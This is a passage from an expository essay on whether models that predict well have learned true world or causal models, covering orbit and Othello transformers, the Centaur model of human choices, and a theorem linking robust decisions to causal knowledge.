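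In "What Has a Foundation Model Found?", Vafa et al. trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. In new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict forces and searched for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance.

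As a control, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The comparison favours the control because the transformer saw only positions. A planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its orbit, so it is almost impossible to infer the mass from the path. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. Someone who knows that force falls with the square of distance could work out the other forces from those two. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion. That transformer also produced a wrong law, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

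The failure to recover Newton's law is convincing, but the five formulas do not necessarily mean that the network learned five laws of gravity. If its force predictions were poor, a search for short formulas could fit the errors differently in each sample. The simulation also generated its orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network could therefore have exactly reproduced the program that generated its training data without representing any forces.

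A broader test fine-tuned each network on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of the system. A network that had learned to represent its inputs by that state should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state. The orbit network often did not, and neither did networks trained on the board game Othello, even though at least 99% of their top-ranked moves were legal. Othello networks trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

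The Othello networks had still learned a lot about the board. A transformer first trained on the game judged which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained on that task from scratch. Vafa and colleagues measured how easily a network applies what it has learned to new tasks, so poor results don't prove that the information is missing from its activations. They do show that predicting moves or orbits well doesn't guarantee that a network will use the true state when it learns something new.

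### A model of human choices

The same question has caused a dispute in psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on over ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. They named the result Centaur.

On people left out of training, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, while the specialised models assigned it 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared.

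Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. One experiment replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against the specialised model's 0.61, where lower is better. Another offered three options instead of two, and the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. The specialised model was a weak baseline there, since guessing evenly among three options would score 1.10. Centaur also beat the original Llama model on logical reasoning, a subject missing from its training experiments.

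Few critics dispute that Centaur predicts well. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady (2025), in a *Science* news article, reports critics' complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and reacts faster than humans can. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found similar differences from human behavior in their own tests, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

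The memory example is a strong objection to reading Centaur as a mechanism. A language model can access every digit in its prompt, while people forget some of them. Two systems with different memories can make the same choices in any experiment that doesn't strain human memory, and adding more participants to those experiments would not reveal the difference.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also raises the possibility that Centaur predicts people's choices without working out what the task requires. In the main tests, Centaur saw each person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. If people tend to repeat themselves, it could do fairly well by copying those choices. Binz and colleagues partly addressed this by letting Centaur play through three tasks using only its own earlier choices. In one of these, its average score was 54.1, close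 to people's 52.8, so simple copying is an unlikely explanation for that task, though other shortcuts remain possible.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that humans did not produce. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human moves in economic games much better than an artificial player's moves (64% against 35%). This shows that the finished model is specific to people, but the same training on the artificial player's moves might have produced an equally good model of that player.

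Centaur's internal activations also predicted brain scans better after fine-tuning, which Binz and colleagues describe as closer alignment with human neural activity. That description warrants caution because similar comparisons, when tested on known networks, could not reliably identify even a network's architecture.

The paper also claims, more modestly, that a good predictive model is a first step towards a unified theory and can help scientists develop one. Most of the objections do not refute this claim. Musslick (2025) judges that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants or an accurate model of cognition, but points out that a simulator can be useful without reproducing the mechanism. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

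### When robustness requires a causal model

Under some conditions, good performance does imply knowledge of causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for agents, meaning any system that makes decisions to achieve a goal. A classifier counts as an agent because it chooses labels with the goal of being correct. An agent's regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decision rule.

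The earlier coin example shows how the proof works. Passive data could not show whether Y copies a fair coin X 90% of the time or X copies a fair coin Y. Now suppose an agent must guess Y without seeing X, and knows that an intervention sets X to 1 with probability m and otherwise sets Y to 0.

- If X causes Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.9m. The best guess switches from 0 to 1 when m passes 5/9, or about 0.56.
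- If Y causes X, the chance is 0.5m. This never exceeds one-half, so guessing 1 is never the better choice.

You can tell which model is true from the agent's guesses as m varies. The switching point, 5/9, also gives the strength of the effect, since 0.5 divided by 5/9 is 0.9. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, the agent might switch anywhere between about 0.53 and 0.58, which narrows the strength only to between 0.86 and 0.95.

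The general theorem extends this to any number of variables. If an agent makes the best decision under every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its success, including ones it never observes. If it has low regret instead of none, they determine an approximate model that may miss weak causes. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine how well it does
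- the best decision depends on how the environment behaves
- the variables include all common causes, and each has finitely many values
- regret is low for every intervention that sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others, and for every random mixture of these.

It also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects the variance of the agent's payoff but never its average. The agent is allowed to know which change has occurred, which makes the result stronger because coping with unknown changes is at least as hard.

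The first assumption rules out most robots and game players, whose actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to these agents, and a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) reports such an extension.

The theorem also implies that if the training data are not enough to determine whether X causes Y, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes.

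However, the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that someone could extract one from its decisions. Richens and Everitt call its decision rule "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. A table listing the best decision for every possible change would satisfy the theorem, although no part of it would correspond to X causing Y. Likewise, two networks that used the two XOR formulas to reach the same decisions would yield the same model of the world. An interpreter therefore can't use the theorem to determine which activations represent a cause or what algorithm uses them.

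### How close real tests come

Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 simulated environments, each designed to meet the assumptions and containing two hidden binary variables. The recovered causal models became less accurate as regret increased.

The other experiments cover far less than the required range of changes. Researchers tested the fish models on one new visual pattern, but not under interventions on every variable in the circuit. The orbit network's new solar systems came from the same distribution as its training data. Centaur was tested on several new experiments, but they did not separately manipulate the mental processes behind people's choices. Success in any of these tests is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply.

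Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes will still have learned part of the causal model, though they do not prove this. They point to earlier work on Othello, in which researchers edited a network's internal representation of the board and the network's moves changed to suit the edited board, even when that board lay outside the training distribution. This is better evidence of a working model of the game than a high rate of legal moves, because the researchers changed the proposed representation and checked how the moves changed. The result is also compatible with the incomplete boards that Vafa and colleagues found, since a network can use a representation of the board to choose legal moves without tracking every piece.
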